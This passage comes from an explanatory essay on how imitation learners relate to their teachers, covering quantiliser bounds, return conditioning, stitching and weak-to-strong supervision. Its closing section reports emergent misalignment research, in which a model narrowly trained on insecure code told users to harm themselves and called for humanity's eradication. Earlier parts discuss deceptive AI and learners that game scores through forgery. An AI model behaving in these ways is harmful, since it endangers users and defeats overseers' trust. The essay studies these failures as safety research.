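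The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the teachers must also be good at different things. Suppose the lawyer scores 90% in both fields, the cryptographer scores 30% in both, and the lawyer writes 80% of everything. The sum is again 0.36 and the copy again scores 78%, but the lawyer alone scores 90%.

To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts about their invented world into 5,000 clusters, each representing a field of expertise. Each simulated source knew some clusters better than others and was right about only 1% or 10% of the facts overall. A source with accuracy $s$ in a cluster wrote down each fact there with probability $\alpha s + (1 - \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ ranged from 0.8 to 1 and a higher value made sources keep more closely to what they knew. With enough sources, the model completed nearly all the facts correctly, even when each source knew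 only 1% of them. Its accuracy rose with $\alpha$.

The result depends heavily on people staying silent about what they don't know. Suppose 100 sources each know a different hundredth of the facts perfectly and have only false beliefs about the rest. With $\alpha = 1$ nobody writes anything false, so an exact copy is always right. With $\alpha = 0.99$ the one source who knows a fact always includes it and each of the other 99 includes a false version 1% of the time, so only about half the statements are true. With $\alpha = 0.8$ about one in 21 is true. A model that gives the most common answer could still be right, because the false versions differ from one another. Abreu and colleagues used a temperature of 0 unless they specified otherwise, so this kind of voting probably contributed to their results at the lower values of $\alpha$.

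### Whether to trust the pool

An exact copy still has the same expected hidden loss as the pool on the same questions, but the limit $k$ now has to describe the pool with each teacher weighted by their share of the answers on each subject, so knowing that the average teacher is trustworthy isn't enough. The copy can make an action up to 1.6 times as likely as an even mixture of the lawyer and the cryptographer would, because one of them supplies 80% of the answers instead of 50%. With $n$ teachers, the factor can reach $n$ if one person wrote all the answers on some subject.

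The people who write most about a subject may have bad reasons for knowing it well. If burglars wrote 80% of the advice on opening locked doors, an exact imitator would give burglars' advice 80% of the time, even if very few of all authors were burglars. Their advice might also be the most effective, in which case performance on the stated objective would not reveal the problem.

The copy's average hidden loss also depends on which questions users ask. Suppose a dangerous subject makes up 1% of the training text but 10% of users' questions. The copy answers each question just as the pool does, but this subject contributes ten times as much to the copy's average hidden loss as it did to the pool's.

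### Selecting by skill

Engineers can also use the prompt to choose which teacher a language model imitates. The model continues a text to fit what came before, so a prompt that describes the author as an expert tends to produce more expert work. In the post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, the AI safety researcher Adam Jermyn suggests a prompt that introduces the author as good and extremely capable. Jermyn notes that the model may still imitate someone who merely thinks of themselves as good, since that person fits the prompt equally well.

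For this to work, the model has to represent how skilled an author is. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, looked for such a representation in a 50-million-parameter model trained on the moves of 16 million Lichess games. Karvonen fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe fitted the same way to a network with random weights.

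A probe can detect information that a model never uses, so Karvonen also changed the activations. Karvonen computed a "skill vector" by subtracting the average activation in 2,000 games by weak players from the average in 2,000 games by strong ones, then added the vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model played against Stockfish's lowest level. Each figure below comes from 5,000 games and counts a draw as half a win.

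| Start of the game | Unmodified | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The 2.6-fold improvement reported in Karvonen's abstract comes entirely from the games with random openings. The model probably treats a random opening as the work of weak players and predicts that they will keep playing badly. The probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled. Raising the skill representation would then restore ability that the model already had.

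The result doesn't show a learner outperforming its teachers. Players in the training games had an average rating of 1690, while the model's 72.3% score against an opponent rated about 1300 corresponds to a rating of roughly 1470. Karvonen suggests that the model had little room to improve from the normal position because its teachers already played better than it could.

Selecting teachers by rating also limits how well a learner can play. A learner that perfectly copies the pool of players rated 2000 can't beat the best of them on average unless different players supply most of the data in different positions. To do better than its best teacher in every position, a learner has to imitate the teachers' best games instead of their typical ones.

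### Selecting by result

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a transformer on recorded runs to predict each action from the current situation and the total reward that the run went on to earn. In use, the engineer enters a desired total, the model produces an action, and the program subtracts the reward it earns from the total still to be earned.

One test used a three-room game in which the player had to pick up a key in the first room to open a door in the third. The training runs came from players who moved at random and succeeded 3.1% of the time. With 10,000 of these runs as training data, an ordinary clone succeeded in 1.6% of attempts, while the model conditioned on success did so in 94.6%. A clone trained only on the successful runs reached 95.1%.

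Conditioning and cloning the best tenth of the data also performed similarly across eight datasets of simulated movement. On a scale where an expert scores 100, the conditioned model averaged 56.1, cloning the best tenth averaged 56.7, and cloning all the data averaged 39.5. When data were scarce, as in some Atari games, conditioning could do far better than cloning the best tenth, apparently because the model also learned from the poor runs.

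### The price of asking for the top 1%

Let $D(\tau)$ be the teachers' probability of a run $\tau$, and let $E$ be an outcome that occurs with probability $q$ when they act, such as a score in their top 1%. By Bayes' rule,

$$D(\tau \mid E) = D(\tau)\,\frac{P(E \mid \tau)}{q} \;\le\; \frac{D(\tau)}{q},$$

because $P(E \mid \tau)$ is a probability and can't exceed one. No run becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. If hidden effects can only be harmful, a learner that produces runs with these probabilities therefore has an expected hidden loss of at most $k/q$. Asking for the top 1% can raise the loss at most a hundredfold.

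When $E$ means a score in the top fraction $q$, this learner is a quantiliser over whole runs. The same proof covers labels such as "written by an expert", where $q$ is the share of the data with that label. But $q$ depends on the starting situation. A score that one run in ten reaches on an easy case may be reached by only one in a million on a hard case, where the limit is then much looser.

In the game with the key, $q$ is 3.1% and the limit is about 32. The model raised the success rate by a factor of 30.5, and any learner that does this must make some successful run at least 30.5 times as likely. The limit for exact conditioning on success is therefore close to the lowest possible for an improvement this large.

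### Does more power mean more danger?

Jermyn argues that quantilising gives little advantage over plain imitation, because it is more dangerous to the extent that it is more powerful. A model that samples once from what good people do is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are rare among the things people do. Stronger selection makes both more likely. A prompt for an exceptional biologist may produce one whose invention makes engineered pandemics easier. Still stronger selection may produce the same biologist on the best day of their life, a biologist more capable than any who is likely to exist, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a biologist.

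On this argument, selection carries two separate risks. Selected actions are rarer among people, which loosens the formal limit, and the people who take them are more capable, so their mistakes or bad intentions can do more harm. Jermyn adds that selection takes a lot of computation. Finding an answer in the top 1% by sampling takes about 100 attempts.

The trade-off is real, but the two sides need not be equal. The worst case grows by $1/q$, while the actual hidden loss $L$ changes according to

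$$E[L \mid E] = E[L] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L, \mathbf{1}_E)}{q},$$

where $\mathbf{1}_E$ is one if the outcome occurs and zero otherwise. If harm is unrelated to the score, selection adds none. If careful surgeons both get better results and leave fewer instruments inside patients, selection by results reduces hidden loss.

Cheating has the opposite effect. Suppose one tax return in 200 contains forged receipts, and forgery always puts a return in the top 1% by tax saved. A learner conditioned on the top 1% forges receipts in half its returns, 100 times as often as the accountants it learned from. Here the hidden loss reaches the limit. Someone who sees only the tax saved can't tell the forgers from the best honest accountants.

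A commenter on Jermyn's post expected the statistical trade-off to matter less than whether the training data were safe. The forgery example supports this, because removing the forged returns from the data would protect the learner far better than choosing a slightly larger $q$.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves a result that makes part of Jermyn's claim precise. Suppose the learner chooses one action by conditioning on success and the teachers then take over. If $V$ is the teachers' chance of success from that situation and $\Delta$ is the expected increase, then

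$$\frac{\Delta}{V} = \mathrm{Var}_{a \sim D}\!\left(\frac{S(a)}{D(a)}\right).$$

The right-hand side is the variance of the likelihood ratio, or chi-squared divergence, so the relative gain in success equals the departure from the teachers by this measure. In Russo's example, teachers play two slot machines equally often, and the machines pay out 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Conditioning on a payout raises the better machine's share of plays from 50% to 50.5%, which raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%. Always playing the better machine would give 50.5%.

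Russo also proves that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate, even over a whole run. When it fails to help, it has hardly changed the policy. A limit on chi-squared divergence restricts rare actions more tightly than the same limit on KL divergence. If the teachers take an action once in a million decisions, a chi-squared divergence of 1 allows the learner to take it about once in a thousand, while a KL divergence of 1 from learner to teacher allows it about 9.5% of the time. But the theorem equates a gain in success with a departure from the teachers' policy, and a small departure can still be harmful. The forgers' action can have a modest likelihood ratio and still be the one that does the harm.

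### Lucky runs

A teacher can get a high score through luck, which a learner can't reproduce by copying the teacher's actions. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a game in which one action always gives a reward of 1. A second action is a gamble that gives 1 half the time and a large loss otherwise, for an average of −2.5. The teachers choose each of these a third of the time and a different gamble on the remaining turns. If an engineer requests a reward of 1, the learner imitates the turns on which the teachers got 1, so it picks the safe action two thirds of the time and the first gamble one third of the time. Its average reward is −0.17, and more data would not improve it.

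When teachers rarely take the good action, many of their wins can come from luck, and a learner conditioned on winning will imitate those too. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that works as follows. Suppose teachers take a good action 1% of the time and win 99% of those games, and take a bad action 99% of the time and win 1% of those. Half of all wins then follow the bad action, so a learner conditioned on winning chooses it half the time. The learner wins 50% of its games, far more than its teachers, who win about 2%, but far less than the 99% it could have won by always taking the good action.

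Their main theorem shows how quickly chance undermines a request. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest probability that the world responds to an action in an unexpected way, $H$ the number of steps, and $q$ the teachers' chance of earning the requested total, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The learner's average total falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{q} + 2\right)H^2.$$

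In a fully predictable world, the learner earns exactly the total the engineer requested. But with 10 steps, $q = 0.01$ and one surprise in 1,000 steps, the theorem allows a shortfall of up to 10.2. That is more than the highest possible total of 10, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although a learner may still do well in practice.

One remedy is to ask the learner for a good average score instead of a good result in a single run. Paster and colleagues group runs by what the player did, in a way that reveals as little as possible about the player's luck, and label each run with its group's average score. This raised the learner's best result from 0.57 to 0.81 in the number puzzle 2048, where 1 is the maximum, and from 0.80 to 0.99 in Connect Four. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) gives a mathematical basis for separating the player's actions from luck by splitting a run's score into the usual average,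 the effect of those actions and the effect of chance.

Russo's simpler remedy, for scores between 0 and 1, is to label each run a success with probability equal to its score. Conditioning on this label improves the average score, whereas conditioning on a high threshold may not. Russo simulated 100 options, one with steady scores averaging 0.9 and the rest with volatile scores averaging 0.5. Moderately high thresholds picked out the steady option and worked better than the random labels. Very high thresholds favoured the volatile options, and the resulting average fell below the teachers'.

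### Scores that nobody achieved

If an engineer requests a score higher than any the teachers could achieve, $q$ is zero and the limit $1/q$ no longer applies. Bayes' rule would divide by zero, so the model's behaviour depends on how the network generalises. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states that the training objective does not constrain what the policy does in this case.

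Asking a model to perform better than its training data sometimes works. Chen and colleagues report that on the Atari game Seaquest they could prompt their model with higher scores than any in the data, and they treat this as evidence that it sometimes extrapolates. However, when Karvonen added too large a skill vector to a chess model, it produced illegal moves and random characters. Neither study measured hidden harms, so we don't know what would happen to them.

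A request can also become impossible partway through a run. If the request is for 100 points and the program has earned none by the last few steps, the request will still be for 100, even if no teacher ever earned more than 10 from that position. *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (2025) proposes estimating the best score that the data support in each situation and requesting that instead. This keeps the request within the teachers' experience, although the estimate may be wrong in situations that are rare in the data.

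### Robots conditioned on good actions

The method is now in use on real robots. $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the company Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. A separate network estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much better it is than what usually happens from that situation. During training, the robot's model receives the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" before the action. When the robot is in use, the model always receives "Advantage: positive".

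On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. These gains are over other versions of the model, so they don't show that the robot outperforms the people who demonstrated the tasks. *ALIGN* (2026), which studies the same kind of conditioning, lists this system among its closest predecessors.

The limit on hidden loss is harder to apply here than in the game with the key, because the training data mixes human demonstrations with the robot's own attempts under earlier policies. If an engineer trained each new model only on the top 5% of its predecessor's output, the limit relative to the original people would be 20 after one round and 8,000 after three. Amin and colleagues keep the human demonstrations in the data and restart each round from the same pretrained model, which they found useful for avoiding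 drift.

They also label every human correction as positive, because they assume that experts always correct the robot well. A bad habit in the corrections would therefore count as good behaviour, whatever its consequences.

Engineers can strengthen the effect of a label by raising its influence to a power $\beta$, a technique called guidance. Guidance can exceed the $1/q$ limit. Suppose the teachers take one action 1% of the time, and that action always earns the positive label, while all others earn it half the time. Plain conditioning makes the rare action about twice as likely, and guidance with $\beta = 10$ makes it 91 times as likely. Amin and colleagues warn that strong guidance can push actions to the extremes of their range and make the robot's behavior aggressive, and they preferred to adjust the threshold for a positive label.

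*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the reweighting formula for several scores at once, so an engineer could condition on both high reward and few recorded accidents. This helps with measured harms, but fewer runs meet both conditions than meet one, so $q$ is smaller and the limit on unmeasured harm is looser.

### Single actions and whole runs

How far selection can depart from the pool depends on what the engineer selects.

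| Method | Largest ratio for one action | Largest ratio for a run of $T$ actions |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of specialists' data | 1 | 1 |
| Conditioning on a run's outcome, predictable world | $1/P(E \mid s)$ | $1/q$ |
| Conditioning on a run's outcome, world with chance | $1/P(E \mid s)$ | Can far exceed $1/q$ |
| Conditioning on a label that covers a fraction $q$ of actions in every situation | $1/q$ | $(1/q)^T$ |
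| Request outside the data | No limit | No limit |

Here $P(E \mid s)$ is the teachers' chance of reaching the outcome from situation $s$. All of these methods except the last use only actions that some teacher takes in the same situation, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. A learner without memory can still join parts of different teachers' runs.

With labels on single actions, the ratios multiply over a run, as they do at a low temperature. Conditioning on a run's outcome avoids this only if the world is predictable. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give a formula for single actions, in which each action's ratio is the teachers' chance of success after the action divided by their chance before it. In a predictable world, the chance after one action equals the chance before the next, so when the ratios are multiplied, everything cancels except the first and last terms,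 and the product is at most $1/q$. If random events between actions change the chance of success, the terms no longer cancel.

Suppose traders have two opportunities a day to make a risky bet. They take each one 1% of the time, and each bet wins half the time. An engineer trains a learner on their records and conditions it on days with at least one win. About 1% of days qualify, so the proof for whole runs suggests that no run can become more than about 100 times as likely. But the learner makes the first bet half the time, and if it loses, it always makes the second, because betting is the only way left to win. It makes two losing bets on about one day in eight. The traders do so on one day in 40,000, so this run has become about 5,000 times as likely. If two losses ruin the firm, the limit of $100k$ badly understates the danger.

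The discrepancy arises because the records of successful days contain no trader who bet twice and lost both times. The learner copies the choices made on those days but faces ordinary odds. Russo notes that the two distributions are the same when a language model only writes text, because each new token has a fully predictable effect on what comes next. The $1/q$ limit then applies to the finished text, but it doesn't cover a run in which the model uses tools, trades or talks with people, because the model can't determine the responses it gets.

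## Combining what no single teacher knew, and learning from weaker teachers

A learner that imitates the right specialist for each question still needs some specialist to know the answer, and for some questions none does. For example, one writer may know which model of lock an office building uses, and another may know how to open that model, although neither could get into the building alone. A learner trained on both writers' texts has the information it needs, but it has to combine the two facts itself.

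### Joining two facts

Abreu and colleagues call this "skill generalisation" and tested it in their invented world of about 54,500 facts. This time each simulated source knew only one cluster of related facts and wrote nothing false. A typical test question was which award a certain film's screenwriter had received, where one source knew the screenwriter and another knew the awards. No single source could have answered any of these questions.

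The model, a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, learned from six million paragraphs of single facts. Its training data also included up to 80,000 statements that joined two facts, to teach it the format, but both facts in each statement came from the same source.

The model recalled single facts almost perfectly, but it correctly answered just 34% of the questions that required combining facts from different sources. Always giving the most common answer of the right kind would score about 20%, so the model combined some facts, but it usually failed to combine facts it knew. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-fact statements in the training data. Varying the phrasing of the single facts raised accuracy to 37%, but varying the phrasing of the two-fact statements made no difference.

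Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step, naming the screenwriter before the award. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into skill selection, because once the model has named the screenwriter, some source contains the award. But no single source could have written both steps. Written steps also help with safety, because a person can read them and see which facts the model combined.

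Why would a network combine facts at all, when it could simply memorise the two-fact statements? Abreu and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions. A table that stores every two-fact statement separately needs one entry per statement. A table of single facts, looked up twice, needs one entry per fact, plus some fixed cost $c$ for chaining the lookups. If the data contain $|D|$ different two-fact statements and the world contains $|F|$ single facts, chaining is the simpler solution whenever

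$$|D| \ge |F| + c.$$

In the experiment, $|D|$ was 80,000 and $|F|$ was about 54,500, so the condition held unless $c$ was above 25,500 entries. When the condition holds, a learner that always finds the simplest solution would answer every question correctly. The real network answered about a third correctly, so the argument is better at explaining why combination can happen than at predicting how often it does.

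Cunningham describes a looser kind of combination, which he calls interpolation. In 2023, he had no clear example of a question that a language model could answer and no person could. But he noted that GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, which made up only 0.02% of its training text. He concluded that it could answer some questions whose answers no Catalan speaker knows. This conclusion is a little too strong, because Catalan speakers know much that they have never written in Catalan. Still, the model was probably combining a language learned from one group of writers with facts learned from others.

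### Stitching recorded runs together

Learners can combine actions as well as facts, joining parts of different recorded runs into a run that nobody recorded. Researchers call this stitching. The clone in the five-state example did it by accident, because it didn't remember whose route it was following when two routes crossed. Engineers would like a learner to stitch on request, so that they can name a destination and the learner will reach it even if no recorded run connects it to the starting point.

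Ghugare and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes where each teacher travelled only within its own region, but the learners had to go from one teacher's region to another's. Learners that simply predicted the recorded action for a given destination mostly failed. The study tested two kinds, one of them a Decision Transformer. Adding layers to the Decision Transformer or giving it ten times as much data hardly helped.

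This is because training pairs each situation only with destinations that the same run later reached. However many runs the engineer records, training never pairs a start from one run with a destination from another, even though both appear in the data. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the test journeys in a popular set of maze tests were already in the training data, so earlier successes on those tests were weak evidence that learners can combine runs.

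Relabelling the training data is a partial remedy. Suppose one run goes from an airport to a taxi rank, and another goes from near the taxi rank to a museum. The engineer can relabel the first run's actions as steps towards the museum, since they would also be sensible for someone going there. This improved one of the learners on five of six maze tasks. It needs a reliable way to tell when two situations are close, because otherwise it can join runs that don't meet, such as two that look close on a map but are separated by a locked fence.

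### Do learners need value estimates?

A program can join runs without relabelling if it learns value estimates, which are numbers for how well things are likely to go from a given situation. The second run shows that the museum can be reached from the taxi rank, so the taxi rank gets a high value. The steps from the airport to the taxi rank then get a high value too, although nobody who took them went on to the museum. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, contrasts this with the Decision Transformer, which imitates sequences in its data and may not reliably produce a combination that none of them contains. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) likewise attributes a related sequence model's limited stitching to its lack of value estimates.

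Experimental results are more mixed. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on eight tasks. Most were mazes in which the training runs covered at most four cells and the test journeys were longer. Plain cloning that was given the destination succeeded in 26% of attempts on average. Four methods that learned value estimates from the same recordings averaged between 8% and 25%.

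The best method, at 35%, was still a form of cloning. During training, its network had the extra task of predicting its own internal description of situations later in the same run. This tends to give similar descriptions to places close together in time, so a distant destination looks more like the familiar places on the way to it. The comparison slightly favours methods with such an extra task, because Lawson and colleagues tried four weights for the task in each environment and reported the best result. In the largest maze, no method could reach the most distant destinations.

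*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of learning values. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate for one situation from the estimate for the next, as in the museum example. Monte Carlo learning uses only what happened later in the same run, so in theory it shouldn't join runs. The programs moved boxes between neighbouring quarters of a grid in training and between diagonally opposite quarters in the test.

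With one box, a temporal-difference learner did this almost perfectly, and two Monte Carlo learners did much worse. With four boxes, the temporal-difference learner failed every time. On a different task, where the test never forced a program into an unfamiliar arrangement of boxes, some Monte Carlo learners also stitched well, and larger networks narrowed the remaining gap for both kinds. All these programs learned value estimates and practised on the task themselves, so the experiment doesn't show that larger clones would stitch better.

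Together, the results suggest that plain cloning can join short pieces when its network treats the right situations as similar, and that value estimates often help but guarantee little on hard tasks.

Recent robots combine skills in more practical ways. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a model from Physical Intelligence that loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, which required combining familiar skills in a new way, while a person talked it through the steps. The model also folded a T-shirt with a robot on which it had never trained for laundry, about as well as expert operators did when they first controlled that robot remotely. Its training data included runs by robots that had already improved through reward training, so these results don't show what imitating people alone can achieve.

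### The valve and the pump

The failures with several boxes show how familiar steps can combine to produce an unfamiliar situation. A program sometimes moved one box to the far corner too early, while the others were still in an intermediate quarter. This arrangement had never occurred in training, and the program got stuck. In a factory, such an arrangement could be dangerous.

Suppose a tank has a valve and a pump. One operator opens the valve only when the pump is off, which drains the tank at 10 litres a minute. Another runs the pump only when the valve is shut, which stirs the contents. Running the pump with the valve open would drain the tank at 40 litres a minute but might burst the pipe. Neither operator has ever done this, and nobody has written down why.

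Each operator works half the shifts. An engineer trains a clone on their records, but the clone can't see the valve's position or remember its own last command. It learns to open the valve half the time and, independently, to start the pump half the time.

| What happens on a shift | Operators | Clone | Litres a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve open, pump off | 50% | 25% | 10 |
| Valve shut, pump on | 50% | 25% | 0 |
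| Valve open, pump on | 0% | 25% | 40 |
| Valve shut, pump off | 0% | 25% | 0 |

If the stated objective is to drain the tank quickly, the clone outperforms both operators, averaging 12.5 litres a minute compared with 10 for the better operator. In each situation as the clone sees it, every command is exactly as likely from the clone as from the operators, which means a likelihood ratio of 1. But half of the clone's runs have zero probability under both operators, and in half of those the pump is running with the valve open.

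If a burst pipe causes a loss of $M$, the operators' expected hidden loss from it is zero, while the clone's is up to $M/4$. As with the copied coin, the clone's loss then can't be bounded relative to the operators' loss, and collecting more records of the same two operators would not help.

If a gauge showed the valve's position, an exact clone would not start the pump while the valve was open, because neither operator ever does. More generally, the classical result that Ghugare and colleagues restate implies that an exact clone visits only situations that some teacher visits, provided it sees everything that affects what happens next. If the harm at each step also depends only on the current situation and action, and harms add up with the same discount as visits, the clone does exactly as much harm as its teachers do on average, even when it joins parts of different teachers' runs. The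 clone can do more harm than its teachers when the harm depends on something it can't see, including what it did earlier.

Even with a gauge, the guarantee holds only for an exact copy that acts as its teachers do. An engineer who asks for 40 litres a minute is asking for something the records don't contain. Ghugare and colleagues used a test of this form, in which two teachers each collected a different key and the learner had to collect both. They rightly counted success as good generalisation, since collecting two keys does no harm. But a learner with no other information about pipes could use the same ability to both open the valve and start the pump.

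The number of combinations makes this hard to check by hand. A hundred practices form 4,950 pairs. If ten operators each use ten of the practices, their records cover at most 450 pairs, or about 9%. Most of the other pairs may be harmless, and some may be valuable, but the operators' good safety record is no evidence about them.

The imitator designed by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, which asks its demonstrator when unsure, would avoid the burst pipe. If its leading candidates are the two operators, it asks what to do about the valve because they disagree. Once the person on shift opens the valve, the second operator's candidate drops out, because it gave that action a probability of zero. The imitator then leaves the pump off. It avoids the bad combination by imitating one operator throughout the run, so it would also miss a good combination.

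### Students stronger than their supervisors

A learner can also know something that none of its teachers knew. Cunningham imagines a model trained on old astronomical records that picks up a cycle no astronomer had noticed. He adds that its answer might depend on how the question is worded. The model might repeat the astronomers' mistake if asked where Venus will be on a certain date, because it is predicting what they would say, but it might give the true position if asked to complete a record of where an observer saw Venus on that date.

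Language models start with much more than an ability to spot cycles, because they have been trained on a large part of what people have written before anyone trains them for a particular task. In 2023, OpenAI studied what happens when such a model learns from a weaker teacher (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*). The researchers wanted to know how people might one day supervise systems more capable than themselves, so they used a small model in place of the people and a large one in place of the future system.

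They first trained the small model, the supervisor, on correct answers. Next they had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained the large model, the student, on those labels alone. Finally they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect teaching. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures how much of the possible improvement the student achieved:

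$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the large model trained on correct answers 80%, the PGR is one half. An exact copy of the supervisor would also score 60%, so its PGR would be zero.

The students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers each, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over 50%. On chess puzzles, they recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when supervisor and student were closer in size. When predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, they usually recovered about 10%.

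Simple changes helped on some tasks. One change rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In chess, it helped to train in stages, with each model teaching a somewhat larger one.

Burns and colleagues think the supervisor mostly brings out what the student already knows. A model can learn which question to answer from a few thousand imperfect labels, even if they are too poor for it to learn the subject from them. The results may therefore look better than they would for a superhuman system, because the student may have read about many of the test subjects during its earlier training. As a check, the team used an old image classifier to teach a newer vision model that had learned from images without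 labels. The newer model recovered about 40% to 60% of the gap, so the effect doesn't depend on having seen the answers before.

### Why failing to copy can help

In the simplest explanation, the student can't reproduce some of its teacher's mistakes. Suppose the true answers lie on a straight line, and the teacher's answers wobble around a line that is slightly too steep. A student that can only fit straight lines will drop the wobble but keep the wrong slope.

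Write $f$ for the truth, $t$ for the teacher's answers and $s$ for the student's. If the student fits the teacher as closely as a straight line can, with unlimited data, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$E[(s-f)^2] = E[(t-f)^2] - E[(t-s)^2].$$

The student's error equals the teacher's error minus the misfit, which is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the teacher's. If the teacher's error is 25 and the misfit is 16, the student's error is 9. If the misfit were zero, the two errors would be equal. Goldberg's models of psychologists gained some of their advantage over the psychologists in a similar way.

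Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, extend this relation between gain and misfit to a much wider range of models. They also find that students improve with a training loss that weights mistakes by the student's own probabilities instead of the teacher's. That loss is less sensitive to the teacher's uncertainty.

A student can outperform its teacher even when both are the same kind of model. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a teacher and a student that are the same kind of linear regression, each with $p$ parameters. The student learns only from $m$ examples labelled by the teacher. If $m$ is at least $p$, the examples determine the teacher's rule completely, and the student reproduces it, including its errors. With fewer examples, the student recovers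 only part of the rule. Under the right conditions, that part contains more of the truth than of the noise. With too few examples, the student loses too much of the truth as well.

*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies a simplified two-layer network and finds conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error reduces the student's error to about a quarter of what it was. Under other conditions, the student doesn't improve on its teacher at all. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that with plentiful data, a student can correct its teacher's labels early in training, but training for too long can then make it worse.

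### When students copy the errors

The experiments show that too much training can be harmful. Burns and colleagues found that students began to fit their supervisors' errors before finishing one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point improved the students considerably, but the team needed the correct answers to find that point. Zeinalpour and Najafi report that a large 2025 study of language models found the same pattern. Beyond some point, training on more examples labelled by the teacher reduced the student's advantage towards zero, even when the student was a much larger model.

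This copying can be measured by how often the student and supervisor agree. On a yes-or-no task, a student that is always right agrees with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating some of its errors. Burns and colleagues found agreement noticeably above the supervisors' accuracy. Larger students agreed less than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit arbitrary labels, and the reward for confidence lowered agreement further.

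This may not continue. Burns and colleagues warn that future models, trained on huge amounts of human text, may become very good at predicting people's mistakes. For such a model, a human supervisor's answer might be easier to produce than the answer its own knowledge supports, much like the model that repeats the astronomers' error about Venus. It would then imitate its teacher more closely without doing the task any better than its teacher.

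A close copy of a weak supervisor can be safer, in terms of hidden loss, than a student that outperforms it. Suppose the supervisor always gives the same answer to the same question, as the chess supervisors did when they labelled puzzles at a temperature of zero. A student that scores higher must sometimes give an answer that the supervisor never gives. If the supervisor solves 20% of the puzzles and the student solves 35%, at least 15% of the student's moves have zero probability under the supervisor. Any improvement over such a supervisor therefore removes the limit on hidden loss.

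A student has more room to outperform its supervisor without departing far from it when the supervisor gives probabilities. If the supervisor gives the right answer a probability of 60% and the student always chooses that answer, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.7, which is no larger a departure than that of a learner at a low temperature. But this applies only to questions for which the supervisor provides probabilities. The student will also face situations that the supervisor's lessons never covered, and its behaviour there depends on what it learned before those lessons.

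### Harmful behaviour from a narrow lesson

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered how much of that earlier learning a narrow task can bring out. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts how training GPT-4o only on examples of insecure code changed its answers to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with other models and other data, including bad advice.

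Training on vulnerable code changed more than the model's coding, even though the method was ordinary behavioural cloning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts a control experiment that suggests why. The same code caused far less misalignment when the training examples presented it as material for a security course.

One explanation is that the model treats its training examples as evidence about their author. Suppose 1% of the authors in its earlier training data were malicious, and a malicious author is ten times as likely as an ordinary one to supply insecure code without a warning. After one such example, the probability that the author is malicious rises to 9%, after two to 50%, and after three to 91%. If the code is for a security course, both kinds of author might be equally likely to supply it, in which case the probability would stay at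 1%. On this account, the training examples determine which author the model imitates, as a prompt can, and the model then imitates that author on every subject.

Experiments on models' internal activity partly support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that existed before the narrow training and were common to four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Removing these directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had no narrow training produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations before the narrow training how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes work that traced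 such features to documents in the original training text.

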